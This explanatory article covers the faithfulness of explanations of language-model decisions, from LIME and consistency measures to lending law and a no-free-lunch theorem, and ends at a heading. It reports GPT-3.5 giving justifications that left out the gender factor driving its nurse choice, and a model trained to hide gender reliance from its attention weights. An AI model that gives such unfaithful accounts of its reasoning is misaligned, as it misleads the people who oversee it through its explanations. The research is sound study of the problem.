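# Faithfulness of natural-language explanations of language-model decisions, and why no simplified explanation is faithful in every neighbourhood

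## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation of an AI system's decision is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what produced the decision. Faithfulness has become more important with language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they can explain their own decisions in ordinary language whenever a user asks. These explanations may be correct, partly correct or invented. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* that language models now screen job applications and grade written work, and that people commonly supervise them by asking them to justify their choices. This supervision works only if the justifications are faithful.

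### Decisions and the forms of explanation

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings ("weights") come from training. The model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A decision is a piece of this output, such as the word "positive" after a film review or the letter "B" after a question about two job candidates. Anyone with the weights can inspect every number in this computation. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that knowing all the arithmetic is not enough to understand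 how the network solves its task.

Explanations of a decision take several forms. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates them with a two-sentence review, "This movie is great. I love it.", which a model classifies as positive. A feature attribution scores each word for its influence on the output, and "great" and "love" would probably score highest. One way to obtain such scores is to mask a word and record how far the probability of "positive" falls. A self-explanation is the model's own statement in ordinary language, for example that the words "great" and "love" indicate a person who enjoyed the film. A chain of thought is also in ordinary language, but the model writes it before the answer, as reasoning towards it.

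Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses probabilities to distinguish reasoning written before a decision from an explanation written after it. Let x be the input and y the decision. With a chain of thought, the model first draws a reasoning text r from p(r | x) and then draws y from p(y | x, r). The reasoning can influence the decision, but y is also conditioned on x, so the model may use something from the input that never appears in r. With an explanation after the fact, the model first draws y from p(y | x) and then draws the explanation z from p(z | x, y), so z cannot have influenced the decision.

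Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model generates self-explanations by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it arrived at its prediction. They add that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision. A given self-explanation may still be correct, but its accuracy needs evidence from somewhere other than the text.

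### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and had excellent problem-solving skills. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in 85% of cases, age in 62% and gender in none. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing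 else. If gender had played no part, the model should still have favoured Candidate B. Instead it chose Candidate A, now the woman, 70% of the time, and again no explanation mentioned gender. One response to the original question credited Candidate B's problem-solving skills, while one response to the swapped question credited Candidate A's age and experience. Each explanation is plausible on its own, and the problem shows only when the question is changed. A changed version of a question, used to see whether the decision changes, is called a counterfactual input.

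The nurse explanations are unfaithful because they leave out a factor that had a causal effect on the answer. Luo and colleagues call this incompleteness. They call the opposite fault unsoundness, where the explanation credits a factor that had no effect. Unsound explanations can look thorough. In tests of models answering clinical questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that only 19.2% of 156 symptom concepts and 31.8% of 170 anatomical concepts had driven the answer.

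Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that an explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody, because nobody could follow it. A list of the reasons people give for their own answers to the same question would be entirely plausible but would have nothing to do with the model. An odd explanation can also be faithful. If an attribution for a film review gives the highest scores to "the" and "a", the method may be at fault, or the model may really rely on those words because of an accident in its training data.

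Unfaithful explanations are most dangerous when they are convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it has legal consequences and the judge has no sign that anything is wrong.

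### Predicting behaviour and describing the steps

Researchers call an explanation "faithful" in two senses. In the behavioural sense, the explanation should fit the model's outputs. Mayne and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), propose a version of this for self-explanations, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. In the process sense, the explanation should describe the internal steps that led from input to output, sometimes called the decision path. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the two senses behavioural and explanatory faithfulness, while *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses the terms "behavioral" and "mechanistic" faithfulness.

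Sorting programs, which Lyu and colleagues mention as a simple case, show how an explanation can predict a program's behaviour correctly but misdescribe how it works. Suppose two programs each sort the list 4, 1, 3, 2 into ascending order. An insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and slides each into place among those it has already handled, so the list becomes 1, 4, 3, 2, then 1, 3, 4, 2, and finally 1, 2, 3, 4. A merge sort splits the list in half, sorts the halves into 1, 4 and 2, 3, and then merges them. Anyone who follows the explanation "the program takes each number in turn and inserts it in the right place" will predict the correct output of both programs for every possible list. But the explanation is wrong about the merge sort's steps, and no experiment limited to inputs and outputs can reveal the error.

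Feature attributions leave a similar gap. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that two processes can give similar weight to the same parts of the input while performing completely different operations on them. Agreement about which inputs matter is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the process. In the philosophy of science, *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly argues that even a scientific model that matches a natural phenomenon on every input does not necessarily share its structure.

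The demand about process is harder to define because it needs a definition of "same steps". Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat an explanation as an algorithm that yields intermediate values at each layer of the network. They call the explanation explanatorily faithful, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that those values closely match the network's own. They place this requirement at the level of the algorithm, the middle of neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, below the purpose of the computation and above the physical machinery. A sentence about a candidate's "age and experience" gives no values for any layer, so a tester has to translate it into a claim about the network's internals before applying the definition.

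Even for tiny networks, experts have disagreed about whether two processes are the same. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock face, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. They reported two algorithms, which both represent each number as a point on a circle. The "Clock" algorithm adds the two angles. The "Pizza" algorithm averages the two points to get a position inside the circle, then finds which slice contains it. When the researchers isolated a single circle in one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

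Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the conclusion. They studied whole groups of neurons together, including groups from the networks published by Zhong and colleagues, and found nearly identical disc-shaped patterns in the supposed Clock and Pizza designs. They argue that both designs implement one algorithm and that the Clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one abstract procedure in both, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem (a result about recovering a number from its remainders), but accepts that the networks differ at a lower level. The dispute is partly about the geometry itself and partly about how much detail counts as part of the process.

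It is also unclear whether a decision always has a single correct path. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough for every candidate explanation to be enumerated. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms fitted the same network under the field's criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that each model has a unique ideal explanation. If the results from small networks carry over to large ones, there may often be several equally good descriptions of a decision's path.

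Whether an explanation should be faithful to the model's behaviour or to its mechanism depends on the question. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), methods that explain a finished model from outside usually focus on behaviour and address why it made a particular decision. Accounts of the mechanism address how the model solves a whole class of problems, and so how it will generalise. A rejected nursing candidate who wants to know whether gender affected the result is asking about behaviour, and we can test that with a counterfactual input.

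### Three assumptions behind the tests

Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three working definitions can rank the same explanations differently, so the choice among them matters. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions that existing tests had in common, which they set out without endorsing.

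The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a tester may reject an explanation method that gives different explanations for models that make identical decisions. A tester may also reject an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's, such as a list of rules that gives a different output when someone follows it.

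The first conclusion is less safe than the second, because they rest on different halves of the "if and only if". The first assumes that identical predictions imply an identical process, and the sorting programs are a counterexample. A method that correctly described one program as an insertion sort and the other as a merge sort would fail the test because its two explanations differ. Lyu and colleagues reject the test for this reason. The second conclusion assumes only that an identical process gives identical predictions, which holds for any deterministic program. But as Herrewijnen and colleagues stress, the same language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and its self-explanations vary too. A mismatch on a single run is therefore weak evidence of unfaithfulness, and a tester needs to compare the frequencies of answers over many runs, as Matton and colleagues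 did with their 100 trials.

The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If an explanation method gives very different explanations for two nearly identical inputs with the same output, a tester may therefore conclude that the method is unfaithful. The assumption is better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it, because one such pair is enough to reject a method, while a proof could require checking the entire input space.

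Lyu and colleagues object with the example of two cat photographs that differ only in fur length. A model may label both "cat" with equal confidence, relying on body shape in one and ear shape in the other. Accurate explanations would then differ because the model itself is unstable. "Similar" is also hard to define for text. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that changing spacing, capitalisation or punctuation can alter a language model's output, so two prompts that look the same to a person may be very different inputs to the model.

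Tests of feature attributions rely on the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Under this assumption, a tester can delete the highest-scoring words and expect the decision to change, or delete the lowest-scoring words and expect it to stay the same. The attribution fails the test if the result differs from what the tester expected.

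However, words rarely contribute independently. In "not bad", the effect of "bad" depends on "not", and separate scores for each word can't capture that. Deleting a word can also leave a sentence that makes no sense, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the word was important. Lyu and colleagues cite evidence of this from image classifiers, which kept decent accuracy with 90% of the input features missing once researchers had retrained them on such images. Conversely, a language model may keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been deleted, which Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute to knowledge stored in the model. This is evidence against an explanation that attributes the prediction to those words, but it doesn't show what the prediction was actually based on.

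All three assumptions are therefore more useful for rejecting explanations than for showing that they are faithful. A method that passes many tests based on these assumptions deserves more confidence, but it may still be unfaithful in a way that none of the tests covers.

### Rules for evaluation

Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed five rules for evaluating faithfulness. The most general is to state which property the evaluation measures, because many earlier studies had mixed faithfulness with plausibility or named neither.

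An evaluation of faithfulness should not rely on people's ratings of an explanation's quality, because those ratings measure plausibility. If people could tell whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The evaluation also should not use gold labels, the correct answers that human annotators supply. A model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do, and a faithful explanation of a mistake will describe bad reasoning. A score that rewards agreement with the correct answer, or with the human reasons for it, favours explanations of what the model should have done.

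Another rule is to distrust claims that a model is interpretable by design. Attention weights, which indicate how strongly a network draws on each token at a given point, can hide what a model relies on, although they once seemed to show its reasoning directly. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to place minimal attention on "he" and "she" while it still relied on gender, so a user who inspected the weights would have seen no bias.

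The remaining rule, perhaps the least intuitive, is that better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg support it with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, so their decisions improve even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

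Under these rules, a tester can still ask people to predict the model's decision from the explanation, without asking them whether the explanation is good, and then compare their predictions with the model's actual output. Lyu and colleagues warn that plausibility can still affect the results, because people may fail only because they don't understand the explanation, or may predict the answer they themselves think is correct. But the wording of the explanation cannot affect the model's output, which the predictions are checked against. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this kind of independence a general condition, on the grounds that a check that can never refute an explanation cannot support one either.

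### Neighbourhoods

Any test of behaviour requires choosing inputs. A neighbourhood is a set of inputs related to the one being explained, with a rule for how often each is drawn. For the nursing question, it could contain versions with different ages, different skills or the genders swapped. Faithfulness is local within one neighbourhood and global over all possible inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that strict faithfulness everywhere was probably unattainable, so they suggested measuring degrees of faithfulness, for example within neighbourhoods of similar inputs.

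Both parts of the definition affect the result. An explanation in terms of age and skills might predict the model's choice correctly whenever the genders stay as they were, and incorrectly whenever they are swapped. In a neighbourhood where the genders are swapped in one question out of a hundred, the explanation is right 99% of the time. In a neighbourhood where they are swapped in half of the questions, the same explanation of the same model is right 50% of the time.

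## Why faithfulness is often asked for only near one input

### Why a short explanation goes wrong somewhere

An explanation is useful partly because it is shorter than the model, but a shorter description has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg base their doubts about strict faithfulness on this loss of information. They argue that an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, so by the pigeonhole principle it must deviate from the model on some inputs. The principle applies because there are more possible models than explanations available to describe them, so at least two models must share an explanation.

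A model that answers yes or no to ten inputs can behave in 2^10, or 1,024, different ways. If an explanation method can produce only 100 different explanations, at least two models that behave differently must receive the same one. These two models disagree on at least one input, but a reader relying on the explanation will predict the same answer for both, so the explanation is wrong about one of them. The shortage of explanations grows quickly with the number of inputs, since 82 inputs allow 2^82 behaviours, a number with 25 digits.

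This argument shows that some models must get an inaccurate explanation, but not that every model must. A model that follows a one-sentence rule can have a perfectly faithful one-sentence explanation, though a large language model is very unlikely to be so simple. The argument also doesn't show how common the errors are or where they fall, and errors on inputs that nobody ever submits would do little harm. A theorem that Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju proved in 2022 comes closer to addressing those questions.

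### Grading faithfulness by region

If every method fails somewhere, researchers learn little from one more counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that researchers nevertheless constructed cases where a method failed and concluded that it was unfaithful. They asked instead for a way to establish when a method is faithful enough to be useful. One possibility is to grade a method separately for each model and task, since it might do badly on question answering but well on the sentiment of film reviews. Another is to grade it by region of the input space. A method that is unreliable in general could still be safe to use for a group of similar inputs, or even for a single input, if a tester can show with some confidence that it is faithful there.

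A simple loan model illustrates grading by region. The model approves a loan if the applicant's income is at least 40 (in thousands), or at least 25 with a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't. It approves an applicant with an income of 30 and a guarantor. Explanation A for this decision is "because there is a guarantor". To test the explanation, we have to turn it into predictions. One natural reading is that the model approves exactly the applicants who have a guarantor. The table compares this reading with the model's decisions for every whole-number income in two ranges.

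| Incomes tested | Errors with a guarantor | Errors without a guarantor | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 to 34 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 18 |
| 20 to 60 | 5 of 41 | 21 of 41 | 26 of 82 |

Explanation A is always correct close to the applicant, but wrong in almost a third of cases over the wider range. It wrongly predicts approval for people with a guarantor and an income of 20 to 24, and refusal for people without a guarantor who earn 40 or more. An explanation that mentioned only an income threshold would be more accurate over the wider range but less accurate close to the applicant.

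### LIME and the local surrogate

The practice of explaining a model only around one input goes back largely to LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They reasoned that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, but that to be meaningful it must at least match the model's behaviour near the input.

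To explain a model's decision about a text, LIME makes many variants of the text by deleting random selections of words, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a surrogate, a simple function that stands in for the model, to these results. LIME chooses the surrogate from a set of simple functions called the explanation class, written G. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues used weighted sums of at most K words, and the explanation consists of those words and their weights. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model.

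In symbols, LIME chooses the function g in G that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which here rules out sums of more than K words. L measures how unfaithful g is near the original input x:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the variants z, and z′ is the list of words still present in z. For each variant, LIME squares the difference between the model's output and the surrogate's, then multiplies it by a closeness weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). D(x, z) is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ is a width that the user chooses.

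The width σ effectively sets the size of the neighbourhood. In the loan example, let the distance between two applicants be the difference in their incomes, and suppose LIME is explaining the decision about the applicant with an income of 30. If σ is 5, a case with an income of 40 has a weight of about 0.02, so the cases at 40 and above that contradict explanation A hardly count. If σ is 20, the same case has a weight of about 0.78, and the errors count much more. The finished explanation does not show which width was used.

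Local explanations can still reveal serious problems that an accuracy score doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of posts it hadn't seen in training. LIME's explanation of one decision gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned an accident of the dataset.

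Ribeiro and colleagues also pointed out that local faithfulness does not imply global faithfulness, because a feature can matter overall but not locally, or the reverse. In the loan model, income matters a great deal overall but makes no difference between 26 and 34. Even local faithfulness is not guaranteed. If the model's behaviour is highly non-linear close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that fits it. The vocabulary of the explanation can also be too limited. For example, a list of which image patches are present or absent cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the sampled variants and showing this estimate to the user.

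### Consistency and sufficiency

Jacovi and Goldberg left it to others to turn degrees of faithfulness into exact measures. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) proposed two in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. Let f(x) be the model's decision on input x and e(x) the explanation that accompanies it. Let x′ be another input, drawn at random from a distribution μ that represents the inputs that arise in practice.

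Consistency requires that inputs with the same explanation also get the same decision:

consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

Sufficiency requires the same decision for every input to which the explanation applies, even if the system explained that input differently:

sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ )

Averaging either measure over all inputs drawn from μ gives a global score. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the difference between consistency and sufficiency with a model that identifies landscapes from photographs. The model labels one photograph "savannah", with the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency covers only the other photographs given this explanation, while sufficiency covers every photograph with a zebra in it, including one where the explanation was "contains a baobab tree".

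Now suppose that the lender's system gives the explanation "because there is a guarantor" only when the guarantor made the difference, that is, to applicants with a guarantor and an income of 25 to 39. If all 82 cases with incomes from 20 to 60 are equally likely, consistency at our applicant is 100%, because the model approved everyone who received this explanation. Sufficiency is 36 out of 41, or 88%, because the explanation also applies to five people with guarantors whom the model refuses. If we draw only incomes from 26 to 34, both measures are 100%. Neither measure counts the 21 people whom the model approves without a guarantor, because the explanation does not apply to them. Those approvals contradict the explanation only if the reader takes "because" to mean "only because".

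A score "at x" is therefore local only in that it belongs to one explanation. The comparison inputs can come from anywhere that μ allows, and a different μ can change the score. Dasgupta and colleagues note that an explanation of an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia. They also split census records into two populations with different proportions of high earners and compared four explanation methods on both. Anchors, which explains a decision by a rule that covers a region of inputs, had the highest consistency in one population (0.93), and SHAP, a feature-attribution method, had the highest in the other (0.89). So a lender that tested its explanations on last year's applicants would need to test them again if the mix of applicants changed.

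Measuring consistency also requires the same explanation to appear more than once. In a test on film reviews, Dasgupta and colleagues included a method that explained each decision by highlighting every word in the review. By definition both of its scores should be 1, because no two reviews with different decisions shared an explanation. But the estimates were 0, because every explanation was unique and had nothing to be compared with. They prove that in such cases no finite sample may be enough to distinguish a perfect explainer from one that scores only 0.5. This makes self-explanations hard to test, because a language model rarely words two of them identically. A tester would first have to group explanations that mean the same thing, and the result would depend partly on the grouping.

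### Legal duties to give reasons for one decision

Legal rights to an explanation also centre on individual decisions. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which contains the regulation's text and official commentary, requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. Failing to reach a qualifying score is not an adequate reason. The lender must also disclose a principal reason that looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car.

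The rule thus forbids both unsound and incomplete reasons, but it requires little detail. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary also lets lenders choose a comparison group, which resembles choosing a neighbourhood. A lender may select its reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income and 10 for length of residence. If people who only just passed average 20 for income and 12 for residence, the main reason is income. If all applicants average 22 and 25, the main reason is residence. The rule allows both methods,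 even though they give the same person different reasons for the same refusal.

Recent changes have left this duty in place. In 2023, the CFPB warned lenders that use AI not to pick reasons from the standard checklist if those reasons were inaccurate or not specific (*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*). It withdrew that circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms in May 2025 (Federal Register), but its *Comment for 1002.9* still requires the reasons to be accurate. Amendments to Regulation B took effect in July 2026, but the main changes that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern other matters, including the removal of the "effects test" for practices that disadvantage a protected group without explicitly targeting it. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that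 two organisations challenged the amendments in court that October.

European law requires more explanation of how the decision came about. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) concerned an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation requires the company to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. The court said that handing over the algorithm is not enough, and that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Our loan applicant, for example, could be told that the model would have refused the loan without the guarantor.

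The EU's AI Act has a separate provision for high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, according to the leasing federation Leaseurope. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets people significantly affected by a decision made using such a system obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

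These duties all concern what happened to one person. A lender could meet the American requirement for each refusal without giving a description of its model that holds for applicants in general.

### The case against settling for local faithfulness

For an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision, a locally faithful explanation may be enough. But explanations in ordinary language rarely state the range within which they hold. A reader told "because there is a guarantor" can't tell from the wording which of three claims is meant. It could mean that the model would have refused this applicant without a guarantor, which is true. It could mean that the model approves everyone with a guarantor, which is false for 5 of the 41 people with guarantors between 20 and 60. Or it could mean that the model approves everyone with a guarantor and nobody else, which is false in 26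 of the 82 cases.

Numerical explanations can have the same defect. Dasgupta and colleagues note that methods such as LIME sometimes do not specify the surrogate's scope, so it is unclear whether an explanation applies to any other input. They therefore assess these methods only on consistency. Anchors avoids the problem because each of its explanations is a condition that anyone can check. For one person in the census data, a loose condition applied to 7,438 records and predicted the model's decision for 95% of them. A version with further conditions applied to only 1,690 records but was right for 98%. Users can see how much coverage they lose for the extra accuracy, which they cannot do with a sentence whose range is unstated.

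Readers are also likely to apply an explanation to other cases, because those cases are often why they wanted it. Suppose two people hear that a friend got a loan "because there is a guarantor". One has an income of 22 and may go to some trouble to find a guarantor, although the model will refuse them anyway. The other has an income of 45 and no guarantor, and may not apply, although the model would approve them. The explanation was accurate for the friend but misled both of them. Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that even experts trust explanations too readily. That evidence is about trust in general, not about the range of cases an explanation covers, but readers who trust an explanation too much have little reason to ask where it stops being accurate.

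Some explanations are global because of what they claim. "I never consider sex" is about every applicant, so a single counterexample makes it false. Suppose that the loan model treats men and women alike except at incomes between 35 and 39, where it refuses women even if they have a guarantor. A tester who swaps the sex of applicants with incomes between 26 and 34 will never see a decision change, so the claim passes this local test. But comparing a man and a woman who both have a guarantor and an income of 37, and are otherwise identical, would disprove it. The legal ban on sex discrimination in lending also applies at every income, so a lender cannot show that it complies by checking only cases close to one refusal.

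Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a partial remedy: showing users a selection of local explanations chosen to represent the model as a whole. This gives a broader view than any one explanation, and it could well reveal that the loan model uses both income and guarantors. But it would reveal the different treatment of women only if the selection happened to include the explanation for a woman with a guarantor and an income between 35 and 39.

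## The proof that no simplified explanation is faithful in every neighbourhood

Explanation A for the loan model, "because there is a guarantor", held for incomes close to the applicant's but not over a wider range. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved that no explanation in the explanation class G is faithful in every neighbourhood unless the model is simple enough to belong to G itself. Their theorem covers numerical surrogates such as LIME's, and extending it to sentences takes further assumptions.

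### Explanation as local function approximation

Han and colleagues studied feature-attribution methods because these often give different scores for the same decision, and users tend to choose between them by personal preference. The methods also have different stated aims. LIME fits a surrogate, SHAP divides the credit among the features by a rule from game theory, and others measure how fast the output changes with the input. Han and colleagues showed that eight popular methods nevertheless all fit a surrogate around one input, a procedure they call local function approximation.

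Suppose we want to explain what a model f does at an input x₀. The framework requires four choices:

- the explanation class G;
- a neighbourhood Z, which is a distribution of random perturbations ξ;
- an operation that combines a perturbation with x₀, such as addition or multiplication;
- a loss ℓ, which measures how far a candidate explanation g is from f on the perturbed input.

The explanation g* is the member of G with the smallest average loss:

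g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], where ξ comes from Z

The average loss must be zero if and only if g agrees with f on every input in the neighbourhood. Without this condition, a surrogate could have zero average loss and still disagree with f on some inputs there.

LIME's closeness weights fit this scheme, because giving nearby variants more weight has the same effect on the average as drawing them more often. In all eight methods, G contains only weighted sums of the features, and the explanation is the list of weights. The methods differ in their neighbourhood and loss.

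| Method | How it perturbs the input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds random (Gaussian) noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random (Gaussian) noise | Gradient matching |
| Vanilla Gradients | Adds noise whose size shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | Multiplies the whole input by a number that approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
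| LIME | Sets random features to zero, favouring variants close to the original | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) | Sets random features to zero, with weights from game theory | Squared error |
| Occlusion | Sets one feature at a time to zero | Squared error |

Squared error compares the outputs of f and g, while gradient matching compares their gradients, meaning how fast each function's output changes as each feature changes.

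The existing method SmoothGrad is a case of the framework. The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights, w, so the loss is the squared distance between w and the model's gradient at each noisy copy of the input. The w with the smallest average squared distance to a set of gradients is their mean, which is what SmoothGrad computes. As the noise shrinks to zero, the mean becomes the gradient at x₀, which is what Vanilla Gradients computes. C-LIME uses squared error rather than this gradient-based loss, but with enough samples it converges to the same weights as SmoothGrad.

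A model with one feature, f(x) = x², shows why methods disagree. At x₀ = 0.5, Vanilla Gradients gives the slope, which is 1. Gradient × Input multiplies the slope by the input and gives 0.5. Integrated Gradients averages the slope between 0 and 0.5, multiplies that by the input and gives 0.25. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The 1 is the rate at which the output changes when x changes slightly, while the 0.25 is how much the output would fall if x dropped to zero. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, list this account of disagreement among the framework's main benefits. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reach a similar conclusion from a wider survey and propose that researchers report the assumptions behind every attribution,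 including the distribution of perturbations.

Some well-known methods fall outside the framework. DeepLIFT, for example, can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, so it cannot be approximating that function. Within the framework, an insertion sort and a merge sort must receive the same explanation for a given neighbourhood and loss, because they compute the same function. The theorem therefore concerns faithfulness to behaviour, not whether an explanation describes the model's internal steps.

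### The theorem and its proof

The theorem needs a measure of how far the model is from the nearest available explanation:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over x of ℓ(f, g, 0, x)

The zero means that the perturbation starts from zero, so ℓ(f, g, 0, x) is the error of g at the input x. Each explanation in G has a largest error across all inputs, and d is the smallest of these largest errors, so no explanation in G has a worst case below d.

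The theorem is that if an explanation g* from G has an error of at most ε throughout some neighbourhood Z₁ of x₀, then x₀ has another neighbourhood, Z₂, in which the largest error of g* is at least d(f, G).

The proof has three steps:

1. Search the whole input space for the input where g* has its largest error. Call it x_adv (for "adversarial").
2. Let Z₂ draw inputs evenly from the straight line between x₀ and x_adv. This line includes x_adv, so the largest error of g* in Z₂ is its largest error anywhere.
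3. Since g* belongs to G, its largest error anywhere is at least d(f, G), by the definition of d. The largest error in Z₂ is therefore at least d(f, G) too.

The proof never uses ε, so the bound holds for every member of G, including those that are inaccurate near x₀. The theorem therefore does not establish a trade-off between accuracy near x₀ and accuracy elsewhere.

Han and colleagues note that the proof makes no assumption about the type of model, and they apply it to both discrete and continuous inputs. The straight line needs a small fix for discrete inputs, because no text lies halfway between two film reviews, but letting Z₂ draw x_adv itself with some probability is enough. The proof also assumes that a worst input exists. If x can be any number, there is no worst input for x², because its gap from a straight line grows without limit, but we can instead choose a point where the error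 is as large as we like.

The name "no free lunch" comes from older theorems about search and learning. *Computational reach of machine learning models is independent of untrained quantum resources* (2023) summarises them as showing that no optimisation algorithm is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Han and colleagues' theorem applies to one fixed model and involves no such average.

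### A worked example

Take f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 2, with straight lines as the explanation class and the absolute difference as the loss. The best line over the whole range is 2x − 0.5. It is 0.5 too low at x = 0 and x = 2, 0.5 too high at x = 1, and its error is smaller everywhere else.

No line can do better. To be less than 0.5 from the curve at both ends, a line would have to be above −0.5 at x = 0 and above 3.5 at x = 2. Its height at x = 1 is the average of its heights at the two ends, so it would be above 1.5 there. The curve's height at x = 1 is 1, so the line would be more than 0.5 too high. Therefore, d is 0.5.

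Now suppose we want to explain the model near x₀ = 0.5, and choose the tangent there, x − 0.25. Its error at any x is (x − 0.5)², which is at most 0.01 between 0.4 and 0.6. Following the proof, we look for the input where the error is largest. This is x = 2, with an error of 1.5² = 2.25. We then let the neighbourhood Z₂ run from 0.5 to 2, so that it includes this error, which is well above the 0.5 that the theorem guarantees.

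| Explanation | Largest error from 0.4 to 0.6 | Largest error from 0.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent, x − 0.25 | 0.01 | 2.25 |
| Best overall line, 2x − 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.5 |

If the explanation class also allowed lines with one bend, d would fall to 0.125. So the bound depends on both the model and how much complexity we allow in an explanation.

### What the bound leaves open

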